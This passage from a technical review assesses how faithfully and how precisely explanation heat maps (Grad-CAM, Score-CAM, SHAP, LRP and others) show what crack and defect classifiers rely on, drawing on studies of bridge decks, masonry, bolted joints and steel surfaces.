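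The third map ranks the crack first, as an inspector would want, but it does worse on infidelity than a blank map because it wrongly implies that brightening the crack would raise the model's score. Infidelity is a poor test for maps that have lost their signs or scale, including most class activation maps, which software rescales to between 0 and 1 for display.

The measures can also contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity and two measures closely related to deletion and insertion can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, a patch may have two cracks, either of which is enough for the answer "cracked". A map that highlights only one of them does well in the insertion test, because restoring that crack restores the score, but badly in the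 deletion test, because the other crack keeps the score up.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use has to justify the choice of measure. An inspector who wants to confirm an alarm may need only one sufficient piece of evidence, so insertion seems the more relevant test. A developer looking for shortcuts in the model needs to know everything it relies on, so deletion is probably better.

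### Four methods on bridge decks

The most complete test on photographs of damage is the comparison that Samsami and Nassar posted in August 2026. They trained two small convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, to classify the bridge-deck patches of SDNET2018. They then made heat maps for all three models with Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM and Score-CAM, and for the convolutional networks also with a gradient-based approximation of SHAP.

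For the deletion and insertion tests, they used deck patches that all three models had correctly classified as cracked, with 30 steps and a blurred copy of the photograph as the fill. For localisation, they cut patches centred on cracks from the DeepCrack dataset and widened the crack masks slightly to allow for small offsets. They then measured how often a map's hottest pixel fell on the mask and what share of the map's heat lay there. A civil engineer also rated 71 overlays without knowing which model or method had produced them, giving a 3 if the heat fully captured the crack, a 2 if it captured part of the crack and a 1 if it did not capture the crack.

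| Model | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Gap | Hottest pixel on crack | Share of heat on crack | Mean rating (overlays) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | Score-CAM | 0.248 | 0.846 | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.259 | 2.80 (5) |
| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.240 | 0.820 | 0.580 | 0.533 | 0.294 | 2.71 (7) |
| | SHAP | 0.428 | 0.918 | 0.490 | – | – | 1.25 (8) |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.349 | 0.708 | 0.359 | 0.513 | 0.342 | 2.60 (5) |
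| MobileNetV3-Small | SHAP | 0.355 | 0.881 | 0.526 | – | – | 1.00 (7) |
| | Score-CAM | 0.425 | 0.905 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.321 | 2.50 (8) |
| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.471 | 0.888 | 0.417 | 0.673 | 0.402 | 2.78 (9) |
| | Eigen-CAM | 0.570 | 0.776 | 0.206 | 0.607 | 0.437 | 2.43 (7) |
| ViT-Tiny | Grad-CAM++ | 0.671 | 0.631 | −0.040 | 0.353 | 0.307 | 1.17 (6) |
| | Score-CAM | 0.687 | 0.587 | −0.101 | 0.620 | 0.487 | 1.40 (5) |
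| | Eigen-CAM | 0.835 | 0.395 | −0.439 | 0.113 | 0.078 | 1.00 (4) |

Samsami and Nassar's main finding is that SHAP had good machine scores but an average rating of only 1.13, so at least 13 of its 15 overlays must have received the lowest mark. On the same two networks, the three CAM methods averaged between 2.5 and 2.75. SHAP scatters its attributions over many small clusters of pixels, and the engineer did not recognise a crack in them.

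Samsami and Nassar overstate a real contrast when they write that an agency going by faithfulness alone would choose SHAP. That holds for MobileNetV3-Small, but on ResNet-18 SHAP has the best insertion area, the worst deletion area and only the third-best gap. Averaged over the two networks, Score-CAM has the largest gap, at 0.54 against 0.51 for SHAP. An agency that chose by the average gap would therefore have picked Score-CAM, whose maps the engineer also liked. However, Score-CAM took about half a second per image on ResNet-18, nearly a hundred times as long as Grad-CAM++.

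SHAP's split result on ResNet-18 may be partly due to the shape of its maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that maps that sharply pick out a region tend to do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) also found that different methods won the two tests on photographs of birds. But on MobileNetV3-Small, SHAP has the best deletion area and only the third-best insertion area, so the shape of the maps can't be the whole explanation.

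On the transformer, every gap is negative. Score-CAM's gap is worse than Grad-CAM++'s, and neither method's pixel order did better than a random one should, although Samsami and Nassar describe Score-CAM as the only method that remained informative there. Score-CAM was better at locating cracks. Its hottest pixel fell on the crack in 62% of cases, against 35% for Grad-CAM++, and it put a larger share of its heat on the crack than any other combination in the table. Its maps therefore find cracks fairly well, but by the deletion and insertion tests they do not show what the transformer used. The paper calls these maps usable, which is generous given that the engineer's five ratings of them averaged only 1.40.

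Eigen-CAM's gap of −0.439 on the transformer is so far below zero that the maps look more inverted than uninformative. With their sign reversed, they would have a gap of about +0.44, better than Eigen-CAM achieved on either convolutional network. A possible cause is that a principal component has no fixed sign, because *v*₁ and −*v*₁ describe the data equally well. In a convolutional network whose features are never negative, the positive version is the natural choice, but transformer features can have either sign. If the software returned the wrong version, the maps would highlight everything except the crack, which would also explain why the hottest pixel hit the crack only 11% of the time. Multiplying the maps by −1 and repeating the tests would show whether they are inverted.

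Samsami and Nassar also report a moderate correlation between the gap and the engineer's ratings. It is about 0.57 across the 11 combinations in the table, but about −0.13 across the eight on convolutional networks, mainly because of SHAP. Most of the overall agreement comes from the transformer, where all the results were poor, so the correlation would not help an agency choose a method for a convolutional network.

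All of these figures come from one trained copy of each network, and each average rating is based on one engineer's scores for four to nine overlays. Samsami and Nassar call the ratings preliminary for that reason. The study also did not compare the maps with a trivial baseline such as an edge detector. For localisation, a map that is always hottest in the middle would have been a useful baseline, because the patches were centred on cracks.

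### Seven CAM methods on a crack-tip model

Talies and colleagues ran a similar test on the network that finds the tips of fatigue cracks in metal from measured surface displacements. They compared four gradient-based methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, a simplified form of Grad-CAM++, and a version that weights each cell separately) with Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the output drops when that map is removed.

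The network outlines a region instead of giving a class probability, so they measured the overlap between its outlines on the original and altered inputs. They altered pixels by adding random noise, calibrated so that altering pixels in random order reduced the overlap roughly linearly. This calibration is sensible because noise that is too weak barely lowers the overlap, whichever map sets the order of the pixels, and noise that is too strong lowers it at once for every map.

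The gradient-based methods clearly did better than the others on the deletion and insertion tests, and they needed fewer pixels to restore 80% overlap. Talies and colleagues concluded that Score-CAM seems unsuitable for this model, although it had outperformed Grad-CAM++ on both convolutional crack classifiers in the bridge-deck study. The two studies agree only that Eigen-CAM performs badly.

For segmentation networks in general, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) suggests deleting the highest-ranked pixels inside and outside the target region separately. For a crack, this would show how much the predicted outline depends on the crack and how much on its surroundings. However, the proposal counts a strong effect outside the target against the map. If the network relies on a nearby shadow, a faithful map should highlight that shadow,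 so the proposal would penalize the map for a fault in the model.

### Why the rankings conflict

Score-CAM's reversal may be due to how it masks the input. Masking a displacement field can create a false change in displacement between neighbouring points, similar to the sharp change a crack produces, and this may have caused the crack-tip network to misplace the tip. The studies also took their maps from different layers, and one explained a single class score while the other explained a whole outline.

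The tests themselves differed too, because one replaced pixels with a blurred copy and the other added noise. The three-pixel crack shows how much the fill can matter. Take the Integrated Gradients maps from a black baseline, (0.5625, −0.125, 0.5625), and from an intact wall, (0, 1, 0), and delete one pixel at a time. The deletion areas are:

| Map | Black fill | Intact-wall fill |
|---|---:|---:|
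| Integrated Gradients from black | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients from intact wall | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Each map scores much better than the others when the test uses that map's baseline as the fill, so both the fill and the baseline have to suit the engineer's question.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for linear models. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients are among the optimal methods when deletion sets pixels to zero, while the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it are optimal when deletion adds uniform noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on a 50-layer ResNet with over 2,000 everyday photographs, and the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. This may help explain why gradient-based methods won the contest that used noise, while Score-CAM, which works by masking,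 did well in the one that used blur. But the proof doesn't cover deep networks or class activation maps.

Differences between training runs could also matter. Talies and colleagues trained ten ordinary copies of their network from different random starting points and measured Grad-CAM++ on each. The deletion area averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18 was only 0.017, and nobody knows whether it would remain after retraining. It might, if all the methods' scores rise and fall together from copy to copy.

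The conflicting studies could both be right, because Score-CAM's faithfulness depends on more than the method itself. Neither ranking is therefore a good basis for choosing a method for a new crack model. Talies and colleagues advise evaluating each model and task separately. A developer who does so should repeat the test with at least two fills and several trained copies of the model, and rely only on differences that persist.

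### Tests on guided waves

Studies of loose bolts have measured infidelity and, unlike the crack studies, how many of the model's predictions change. Their data come from two aluminium plates joined by 16 bolts. Each of four sensors in turn sends an ultrasonic wave through the plates while the other three record it. The network receives the 12 recordings as one string of 18,000 numbers and predicts which bolt, if any, is loose.

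Hu, Yue and Groves (2024), in *Damage Classification of a Bolted Connection using Guided Waves*, developed Deep Grad-CAM, which passes Grad-CAM's scores back through the convolutional layers instead of simply stretching them to the length of the signal. Its infidelity was much lower than Grad-CAM's. They interpret this as a significant improvement in accuracy and reliability. It may be, but part of the difference could come from the scale of the maps' values. If the perturbations hardly change the model's score, a map with small values gets a low infidelity wherever its peaks are, as the blank map did in the example.

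A larger comparison by Hu, Salmani Pour Avval and colleagues (2025), *Explainable artificial intelligence study on bolt loosening detection using Lamb waves*, ranked six methods on five measures, in a computer simulation and in a laboratory experiment. The overall rankings were almost identical, and Smooth Simple Taylor, a method introduced in the study, came first both times, just ahead of squared gradients. But the ranking on infidelity, the measure that most directly tests faithfulness, changed most between simulation and experiment. Two other measures give higher scores to maps that match the signal change caused by a loose bolt, which is closer to testing localisation. The remaining two concern noise and a check with randomised labels. A high total score is therefore only weak evidence that a method is faithful.

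The most informative test is "feature sensitivity", from Hu, Yue and Groves (2024), in *Loose bolt localization and torque prediction in a bolted joint*. They took the *n* numbers that a method ranked highest in each signal, multiplied them by random values, and measured how far the network's accuracy fell:

$$\mathrm{FS} = \text{accuracy on original signals} - \text{accuracy after perturbing the top } n$$

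Changing the 100 numbers that Smooth Simple Taylor ranked highest, less than 0.6% of the signal, cut the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 26.6%. With the other five methods, accuracy stayed above 75%. The best method changed with the task, even on the same plates. When ten classes with different bolt torques were added, Deep Taylor, a method related to LRP, moved slightly ahead. Changing the numbers it ranked highest cut accuracy to 12.9%, compared with 15.9% for Smooth Simple Taylor.

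They then used each method's map to choose one of the 12 recordings, and tested how well a new network could locate the loose bolt from that recording alone. The average error was 5.8 mm with the recording chosen using Smooth Simple Taylor, 6.2 mm with all 12 recordings, and 13.5 mm with a recording picked at random. This is good evidence that the map highlighted useful information. In the torque experiment, though, the random recording gave more accurate bolt locations than the recordings chosen using any of the three CAM methods. Squared gradients did as well as the two leading methods despite a low feature sensitivity, because all three led to the same recording. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't reliably rank every method.

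Feature sensitivity would be easy to adapt to photographs. Researchers could replace the highest-ranked pixels in every cracked patch with intact concrete and count how many patches the model then classifies as intact. That count of missed cracks would mean more to an engineer than the area under a curve. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with randomly chosen pixels, a comparison that the bolt study lacks.

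### Images unlike any the model has seen

A random multiplier can create spikes in the signal that no sensor would record. The network's accuracy might then fall sharply because the signal is unrealistic, rather than because the evidence is gone. This is the main objection to every test that removes or alters part of the input. Picard and colleagues credit it to Hooker and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that such tests can't separate the two causes.

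Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered photograph was from the nearest training photograph, as represented inside the network. About 80% of the insertion area came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images still close to it. *Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion for the same reason. The insertion ranking changed less with the fill, but that stability may be misleading, because a method can do well just by making the image look normal again in as few steps as possible. The network also confidently assigned a class to most images that contained only fill, so the fills are not neutral.

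For a crack classifier, black is probably the worst fill. A dark patch with sharp edges on pale concrete can look like a hole, an open joint or a wide crack. Filling an accurately traced crack with black can therefore raise the score, as it did in the three-pixel example, so the best map could get one of the worst deletion areas. A mid-grey fill is less dark but can still leave sharp edges.

Blur avoids the sharp edges, but it removes narrow cracks more completely than wide ones. *FRInGe* (2026) averages over a window about a tenth as wide as the image, which is 23 pixels for a photograph 224 pixels wide. A straight crack two pixels wide would keep only about 9% of its contrast, so a deletion test with this blur would work for hairline cracks. A crack 40 pixels wide would stay as dark as before along its centre, so the test could fail on the most serious cracks.

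Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion, because restoring an oval region on a plain canvas might lead a classifier to predict a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Using these fills on concrete brings back the problem of patches that look like damage.

When the insertion test starts from a blurred wall, any sharp, dark line it restores will stand out more than it did in the original photograph, whether the line belongs to a crack, a joint or the edge of a stain. A map that only traces edges could therefore get a high insertion area without containing any information about the model. This might have helped SHAP reach 0.918 on ResNet-18. A simple check would be to run the test on intact patches. If the probability of "cracked" jumps halfway through and falls again at the end, the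 test is making intact patches look cracked to the model.

### Retraining, in-filling and mosaics

One reply to the objection is a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test photographs, train a new network on the altered training photographs, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new network is used to missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. ROAR takes a lot of computation, because each method and each amount of removal needs its own network.

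Retraining can also give an accurate map a poor result, because it tests what a new network can learn rather than what the original one used. Suppose a map for the classifier that labels shaded walls as cracked correctly highlights only the shadow. After researchers remove the shadows and retrain, the new network learns to use the cracks and is as accurate as before. The shadow would then seem hardly to matter, although the original classifier relied on nothing else. Similarly, if a map accurately traces the cracks, removing them leaves crack-shaped holes, from which a new network could easily learn which walls were cracked.

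Better in-filling addresses the objection more directly, and cracks seem well suited to it. A program that fills gaps from their surroundings should replace a thin crack with plausible concrete, leaving an image much like the intact patches in the training data. Wu and colleagues used background pixels in this way to thin a crack step by step, though not in the order given by a heat map.

In-filling works less well when a model relies on a misleading cue. Picard and colleagues use the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow around them. When a test deletes the snow, the in-filling program replaces it with new snow, and when the test deletes the dog, the program adds more snow. The shadow classifier would have the same problem. If the test deletes part of a shaded wall, the program will usually paint more shaded wall, so the score stays high and the test wrongly counts against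 the map that highlights the shadow. The map that highlights the crack would do no better, so the test could not distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one.

Picard and colleagues therefore recommend a fill that does not depend on the photograph. For each network, they compute an image that brings the values entering its last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image carries almost no evidence for any class. This fill removed information more effectively than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training data. They tested it on models for everyday photographs, and each crack classifier would need its own.

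Maps can also be tested without removing anything from the image. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) builds on an earlier test that arranges four complete photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class in question and two from other classes. The score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls on the two photographs from the class in question. For cracks, a mosaic could combine two cracked and two intact patches, and a map with equal heat everywhere would score 50%. The seams between patches might look like joints or cracks, so researchers would need to check that the model still classifies mosaics of four intact patches as intact.

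The mosaic test would not penalise a faithful map for revealing a shortcut. If the cracked patches are shaded and the intact ones sunlit, heat on either the shadows or the cracks counts as correct, so the test can't show which of the two the model used. Finding out requires editing the shadow and the crack separately.

Fresz and colleagues also propose a check on the measures, borrowed from psychological testing. They use a measure to rank the explanation methods on each image, then calculate how closely the rankings agree across images, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If agreement is low, the method with the best average may be a poor choice for a new photograph. Samsami and Nassar report only averages, so their figures don't show whether Score-CAM's narrow lead on ResNet-18 holds for most patches or comes from a few.

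## Whether the maps coincide with the damage

Localisation is easier to test than faithfulness because researchers need only the heat map and a mask in which people have marked the damage. They don't have to run the model on altered images. Cracks are so thin, though, that an error of one pixel can halve the score.

### How to measure overlap

Two common measures use the heat map directly. The pointing game reports the share of images in which the hottest pixel lies on the marked damage. Energy within the mask is the share of a map's total heat that lies on the damage. A map with a sharp peak on the crack and a lot of faint heat elsewhere scores well on the pointing game but poorly on energy.

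Other measures need a threshold, which turns the heat map into a black-and-white outline. With *TP*, *FP* and *FN* again standing for crack pixels highlighted, intact pixels highlighted and crack pixels missed, they are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the crack, and recall is the share of the crack that the map highlights. The F1 score combines the two. IoU, or intersection over union, divides the area where the map and the mask overlap by the total area they cover. It ranks any two outlines in the same order as F1 but gives lower numbers, so an F1 of 50% corresponds to an IoU of 33%.

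Suppose a crack is 2 pixels wide and 100 pixels long, in a patch of 224 by 224 pixels. Four outlines would score as follows:

| Highlighted region | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Measured width |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 pixels wide, shifted sideways by 1 pixel | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 2 pixels |
| 6 pixels wide, centred on the crack | 33% | 100% | 50% | 33% | 6 pixels |
| Exactly on the crack, but only half its length | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 2 pixels |
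| The whole patch | 0.4% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.4% | – |

The first two outlines have the same F1, but an engineer would much prefer the first. It gives the right width and is only one pixel out of place, which could easily be a mistake by the person who drew the mask. The second triples the width, which on the Italian inspection form would move a 1.1 mm crack in a column to the heaviest damage level, starting at 3 mm. The third outline has the highest F1 but would halve the recorded length.

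Wide cracks don't have this problem. If the crack were 20 pixels wide, an outline shifted by one pixel would score 95%. Researchers sometimes widen the masks of thin cracks to allow for small shifts, as Samsami and Nassar did on DeepCrack, but this can hide errors in width. If the thin crack's mask were two pixels wider on each side, the outline three times as wide as the crack would get an almost perfect score.

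### Eight methods on masonry walls

Forest and colleagues conducted the most detailed localisation study of structural cracks, comparing eight explanation methods on masonry walls. They applied six to the same VGG-11 classifier: Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, its SHAP version DeepLiftShap, GradientShap and LRP. The seventh, NN-Explainer, trains a second network to draw a mask. The aim is for the classifier to detect a crack from the masked region alone and to classify the rest of the image as intact wall. The eighth is a B-cos network, a classifier whose layers are designed so that its calculation for any one image reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels.

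The 309 test patches came from three photographs that had not contributed any training patches. The VGG-11 classifier recognised 79 of the 100 cracked patches and 99% of the intact ones, while the B-cos network recognised only 52 of the cracked ones. For comparison, Forest and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on crack masks from the training patches. The table gives the results for one thresholding method followed by the same clean-up steps for every map. The last two columns are average percentage errors in the area of the crack and in its maximum width:

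| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Area error | Width error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepLiftShap | 38.2% | 36.4% | 40.2% | 104% | 189% |
| LRP | 37.4% | 35.1% | 40.2% | 91% | 163% |
| DeepLift | 34.4% | 28.8% | 43.0% | 146% | 265% |
| Integrated Gradients | 27.7% | 20.8% | 41.6% | 271% | 269% |
| NN-Explainer | 24.8% | 14.7% | 81.3% | 716% | 430% |
| Input×Gradient | 23.3% | 14.4% | 61.6% | 448% | 359% |
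| GradientShap | 20.6% | 14.1% | 38.4% | 339% | 296% |
| B-cos network | 16.6% | 9.6% | 61.6% | 1,326% | 195% |
| U-Net (trained on masks) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.2% | 20% | 21% |

The best maps clearly contain information about where the crack is. Highlighting every pixel would score about 4.7%, and the greyscale photograph scored 18.1% at its most favourable threshold. Input×Gradient and GradientShap scored only slightly higher than the photograph, even with their own best settings, so for these two methods the classifier and the explanation together located cracks little better than pixel darkness alone.

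The errors in width are more serious than one would expect from the F1 scores. LRP, the most accurate of the eight methods, had an average error of 5.1 mm in maximum width, well over the 3 mm limit on the Italian form. The U-Net's average error was 0.7 mm. The best maps were about as accurate as the U-Net only in counting the cracks in each patch.

The maps miss 60% of the crack pixels, but they also make cracks look too wide. Forest and colleagues found that thin cracks tend to disappear when a patch contains several, because their attributions are lost in the noise. The clean-up merges neighbouring specks into solid shapes, and its last step can fill gaps of up to about 50 pixels, or 21 mm on the wall. The outline may therefore be far too wide in one place and absent in another.

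The clean-up also accounts for much of the score. Without it, DeepLiftShap's F1 was 24.0%. The threshold can matter even more. In an additional test with a ResNet-18 classifier, the same DeepLiftShap maps scored 7.0% with the simple threshold, which highlighted almost the whole patch, and 37.5% with a method that fits three bell curves to the attributions and keeps the pixels that probably belong to the highest one. An F1 score therefore depends on the classifier, the explanation method and the image processing.

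The ranking of the methods also changed with the classifier. On a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients reached an F1 of 46.8%, the highest of any explanation in the study, although the transformer recognised slightly fewer cracked patches than VGG-11 did. LRP was nearly the best method on VGG-11, but its coarse map on the transformer reached only 24.1%. Forest and colleagues did not tune the image processing for the two additional classifiers, so tuning could probably improve these results.

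### Following a crack as it grows

An inspector who returns to the same crack every year mainly needs to know whether it has grown. A heat map that always showed the crack at twice its true width would still show growth. Forest and colleagues tested this with artificial cracks because they had no photographs of real cracks growing. They drew the centre line of a real crack on an intact patch and thickened it in steps to make a sequence of five images. They did this for 100 patches.

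With LRP, the estimated area and width grew fairly steadily. Their average correlations with time were 0.84 and 0.80, where 1 means perfectly linear growth, and the estimated growth rates were off by 36% and 38%. The U-Net's growth rates were off by about 12% and 11%. DeepLiftShap's were off by 88% and 74%, despite its slightly higher F1. With NN-Explainer, the correlation for area was −0.81, so the estimated area tended to shrink as the crack grew.

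In the one sequence that Forest and colleagues illustrate in detail, LRP produced a poor map for the first image, where the crack was thinnest. The classifier gave "cracked" a probability of only 0.66 for that image, and the estimates of area and width were wrong. For the other four images, the probability was 1.00 and the estimates followed the crack. The early failure is a problem for monitoring because inspectors measure all later growth against the first record of a crack.

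The averages probably understate the problem. Forest and colleagues removed every image that was classified as intact, and then every sequence with fewer than three images left, which reduced the 100 sequences to 87. The simulated cracks also grew very fast, by 5 pixels on each side per step. That is 4.3 mm in total at the scale of these photographs, whereas an inspector may need to detect a change of a fraction of a millimetre. However, LRP might do better on real cracks, because the artificial ones did not look quite like them, which made the explanations worse in general.

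### When LRP matched a U-Net

Seibold and colleagues had earlier reported a much smaller difference between LRP and a U-Net than the one on the masonry walls, where LRP had an IoU of 0.23 and the U-Net 0.72. They used both mixtures of rules described earlier to turn LRP maps into outlines of cracks in sewer pipes and of cracks and holes in magnetic tiles. On the sewer pipes, the best LRP outlines had an IoU of 0.340, against 0.321 for the U-Net. On the tiles, the figures were 0.466 and 0.461. Both LRP results came from the older mixture, not from the one that Seibold and colleagues had found by experiment.

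Most of the difference comes from the U-Nets' training data. Seibold and colleagues trained theirs on only 60 masks for the sewer pipes and 119 for the tiles, while the masonry training set contained 301 cracked patches, all from the same walls as the test patches. LRP can therefore compete with a segmentation network trained on very few masks, but probably not with one trained on several hundred suitable masks. Even the close result slightly overstates LRP's performance, because it is the best of 12 combinations of classifier, rules and threshold, and there was only one U-Net for each dataset.

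The two methods made different mistakes. In the sewer pipes, the U-Net marked deposits and strong changes in brightness as cracks. LRP did so less often, but its outlines were wider than the cracks, as they were on the masonry. On the tiles, LRP often highlighted the edge of a small defect and left the inside empty. These results depended heavily on setting a separate threshold for each image. When Seibold and colleagues rescaled the sewer maps and applied one threshold to all of them, the outlines were barely better than chance.

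### More lenient measures

Some studies of defects use measures on which a poor map can score well. *Visualization for Explanation of Deep Learning-Based Defect Detection Model* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM maps with hand-marked cracks, leaks, peeling and exposed reinforcing bars in concrete. Its "visualizing evaluation index" is the share of the marked pixels where the heat exceeds half of its range. This is recall, so a map that highlighted the entire photograph would get a perfect score.

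Shin and colleagues made high recall even easier to achieve by shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG16 has only 4 by 4 cells, so a single hot cell covers a sixteenth of the photograph. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the small feature maps limit what the heat maps can show. Adding precision to the index would at least penalise maps that cover too much.

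For defects in steel sheets, Lorentz, Aouada and colleagues, in *Explaining Defect Detection with Saliency Maps*, propose a "distance pointing game". They object that energy within the mask treats heat just beside a defect as badly as heat on the far side of the image, although heat nearby would still direct an inspector to the right place. Their measure reduces the penalty for near misses:

$$D = \frac{\sum_p H_p M_p}{\sum_p H_p M_p + \sum_p H_p d_p}$$

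Here *Hₚ* is the heat at pixel *p*, *Mₚ* is 1 on the defect and 0 elsewhere, and *dₚ* is the distance to the nearest defect pixel divided by the image's diagonal. If half of the heat is on the defect and the other half is a tenth of the diagonal away from it, the energy within the mask is 0.50 but *D* is 0.91.

This makes sense for directing attention, but it makes high scores easy to get on large defects. Take a defect that fills a vertical band 80 pixels wide in the middle of a patch 256 pixels wide. A map with equal heat everywhere, which directs attention nowhere, would have a *D* of about 0.79. Lorentz and colleagues report a median of 0.83 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.77 for DeepLift with a black baseline, so it is hard to say how good these results are without knowing how large the defects were. (Their text nevertheless ranks DeepLift first, which contradicts their own table.)

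DeepLift's result also depended on two settings. Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the photograph lowered the median from 0.77 to 0.46, and so did keeping the black baseline but leaving negative attributions in the map. Lorentz and colleagues included only the 1,984 defective patches that their network had classified with at least 90% confidence, because uncertain decisions give fuzzy explanations. The masonry sequence points to the same problem with uncertain decisions. The published localisation scores may therefore be too high for uncertain cases, where an inspector would most want a map.

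### Newer ways to outline cracks without masks

Researchers have since found better ways to outline cracks from photographs labelled only as cracked or intact. Ma, Song and colleagues (2025), in *WP-CrackNet*, use class activation maps as rough training labels. A refinement step adjusts the maps so that neighbouring pixels of similar colour get the same label, and a segmentation network then learns from the result. Meanwhile, the classifier's training pushes its maps to cover the whole crack. Ma and colleagues compared the system with other methods that learn from such photographs and with segmentation networks trained on masks:

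| Dataset | Best earlier method that learns from image labels, IoU | WP-CrackNet, IoU | Best network trained on masks, IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crack500 | 33.6% | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepCrack | 61.5% | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| CFD | 6.3% | 38.2% | 40.6% |

An earlier method that uses no labels came close to WP-CrackNet on Crack500, with an IoU of 44.7%. On CFD, which contains cracks 1 to 3 mm wide, it reached only 10.3%, and the earlier methods that learn from image labels failed almost entirely. WP-CrackNet did nearly as well there as the best network trained on masks, perhaps partly because Ma and colleagues enlarged the photographs and cut them into nine pieces. This is an impressive result for outlining cracks, but the final outline comes from a separate network trained on the refined maps, so it no longer explains the classifier's decision.

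More detailed maps do not always match the damage better. *Region-Aware CAM* (Dong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on photographs of electrical components, LayerCAM and FullGrad, which add detail from early layers, matched the marked defects slightly less well than the coarser Ablation-CAM. LayerCAM highlighted too little of the defect, and FullGrad too much of the background. The paper's own method, which removes weak gradients before computing the map, achieved an IoU 7 percentage points higher than Ablation-CAM's.

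General-purpose segmentation models are now a stronger alternative, since they need no labelled cracks. One such model, SAM3, outlines whatever a short text prompt names. *Rapid-Deployment Crack Measurement Based on SAM3 Semantic-Edge Response Decoding* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average IoU of 54% on five datasets when the prompt was just "crack". Combining the model's internal response with a simple edge detector raised this to 58%, compared with about 62% for the best network trained on each dataset's masks. On DeepCrack, SAM3 alone reached 80%, well above WP-CrackNet's 69%, although the two studies prepared the images differently.

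Even the best version that Song and colleagues tested misjudged the local width of cracks by 5.5 pixels on average, more than the width of many cracks, and their area by 26%. Some general models perform worse. SAM2, the previous version, scored an F1 of only 12.9% on road cracks in *Inspect Any Crack* (2026) before any training on cracks. But the researchers prompted it with a box around the whole image, which does not tell the model to look for cracks.

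### Why overlap does not establish faithfulness

A map can locate damage well without being a good explanation of the classifier. On the masonry walls, the U-Net's outlines matched the cracks far better than any of the eight explanations did, but they contain no information about the classifier, because the U-Net is a different network.

An explanation method can have the same fault to a lesser degree. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) points out that a method that always favours the foreground will score higher on localisation, whatever the model does. On concrete, a method that favours dark lines, for instance because it uses a pale baseline, would have this advantage.

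A faithful map can also overlap poorly with the damage. A classifier only has to decide whether a patch contains a crack, and a short piece of the crack may be enough. If it relies on 20 of the 100 pixels along the thin crack in the earlier example, a perfectly faithful map highlights only those 20, which gives a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%. The outline that triples the crack's width would have a higher F1.

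Something like this may have happened on CFD. The earlier methods that learn from image labels had a precision of 78–94% and a recall of 2–6%, meaning that most of what they marked was crack but they missed nearly all of the crack area. Ma and colleagues note that class activation maps typically highlight only the most distinctive parts of an object. The refinement step could also have removed thin cracks, so the figures don't prove that the classifiers used only short pieces of the cracks.

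Pixels beside a crack can be legitimate evidence too. Forest and colleagues assume that only pixels belonging to a crack should contribute to the class "cracked". But the three-pixel classifier in the discussion of gradients detects a crack by the contrast between a dark pixel and its brighter neighbours, and most useful crack detectors probably rely on contrast in some way. A faithful map that marked a two-pixel-wide crack and one pixel of wall on each side would have a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67%.

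A classifier may rely on something other than the damage. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can mark where an object is, but not which evidence a model will use. If the model relies on the surroundings, a map that shows this gets a lower localisation score. Shin and colleagues found photographs that their model classified correctly although the heat lay on the background, and they call such results "random answers" caused by insufficient training. Some may be, but a classifier that relies on shadows would produce the same pattern without answering at random.

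A medical study, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026), measured localisation and faithfulness on the same models. The researchers trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in scans. It was about 95% accurate on pituitary tumours, but the hottest pixel of the Grad-CAM map lay on the tumour in only 7% of those scans. Earlier research had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image. The maps may therefore have correctly shown which parts of the image the network used, although the experiment can't confirm this.

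They then trained a second version whose maps were meant to stay consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. Across all three tumour types, the pointing game rose from 27% to 36% and the energy within the mask from 11% to 18%. The faithfulness results were mixed. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, stayed at 0.57. Each version is a different model with its own levels of confidence, so small differences in these tests mean little. Still, anyone looking only at localisation would have concluded that the explanations had become much better.

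### Rough outlines at low cost

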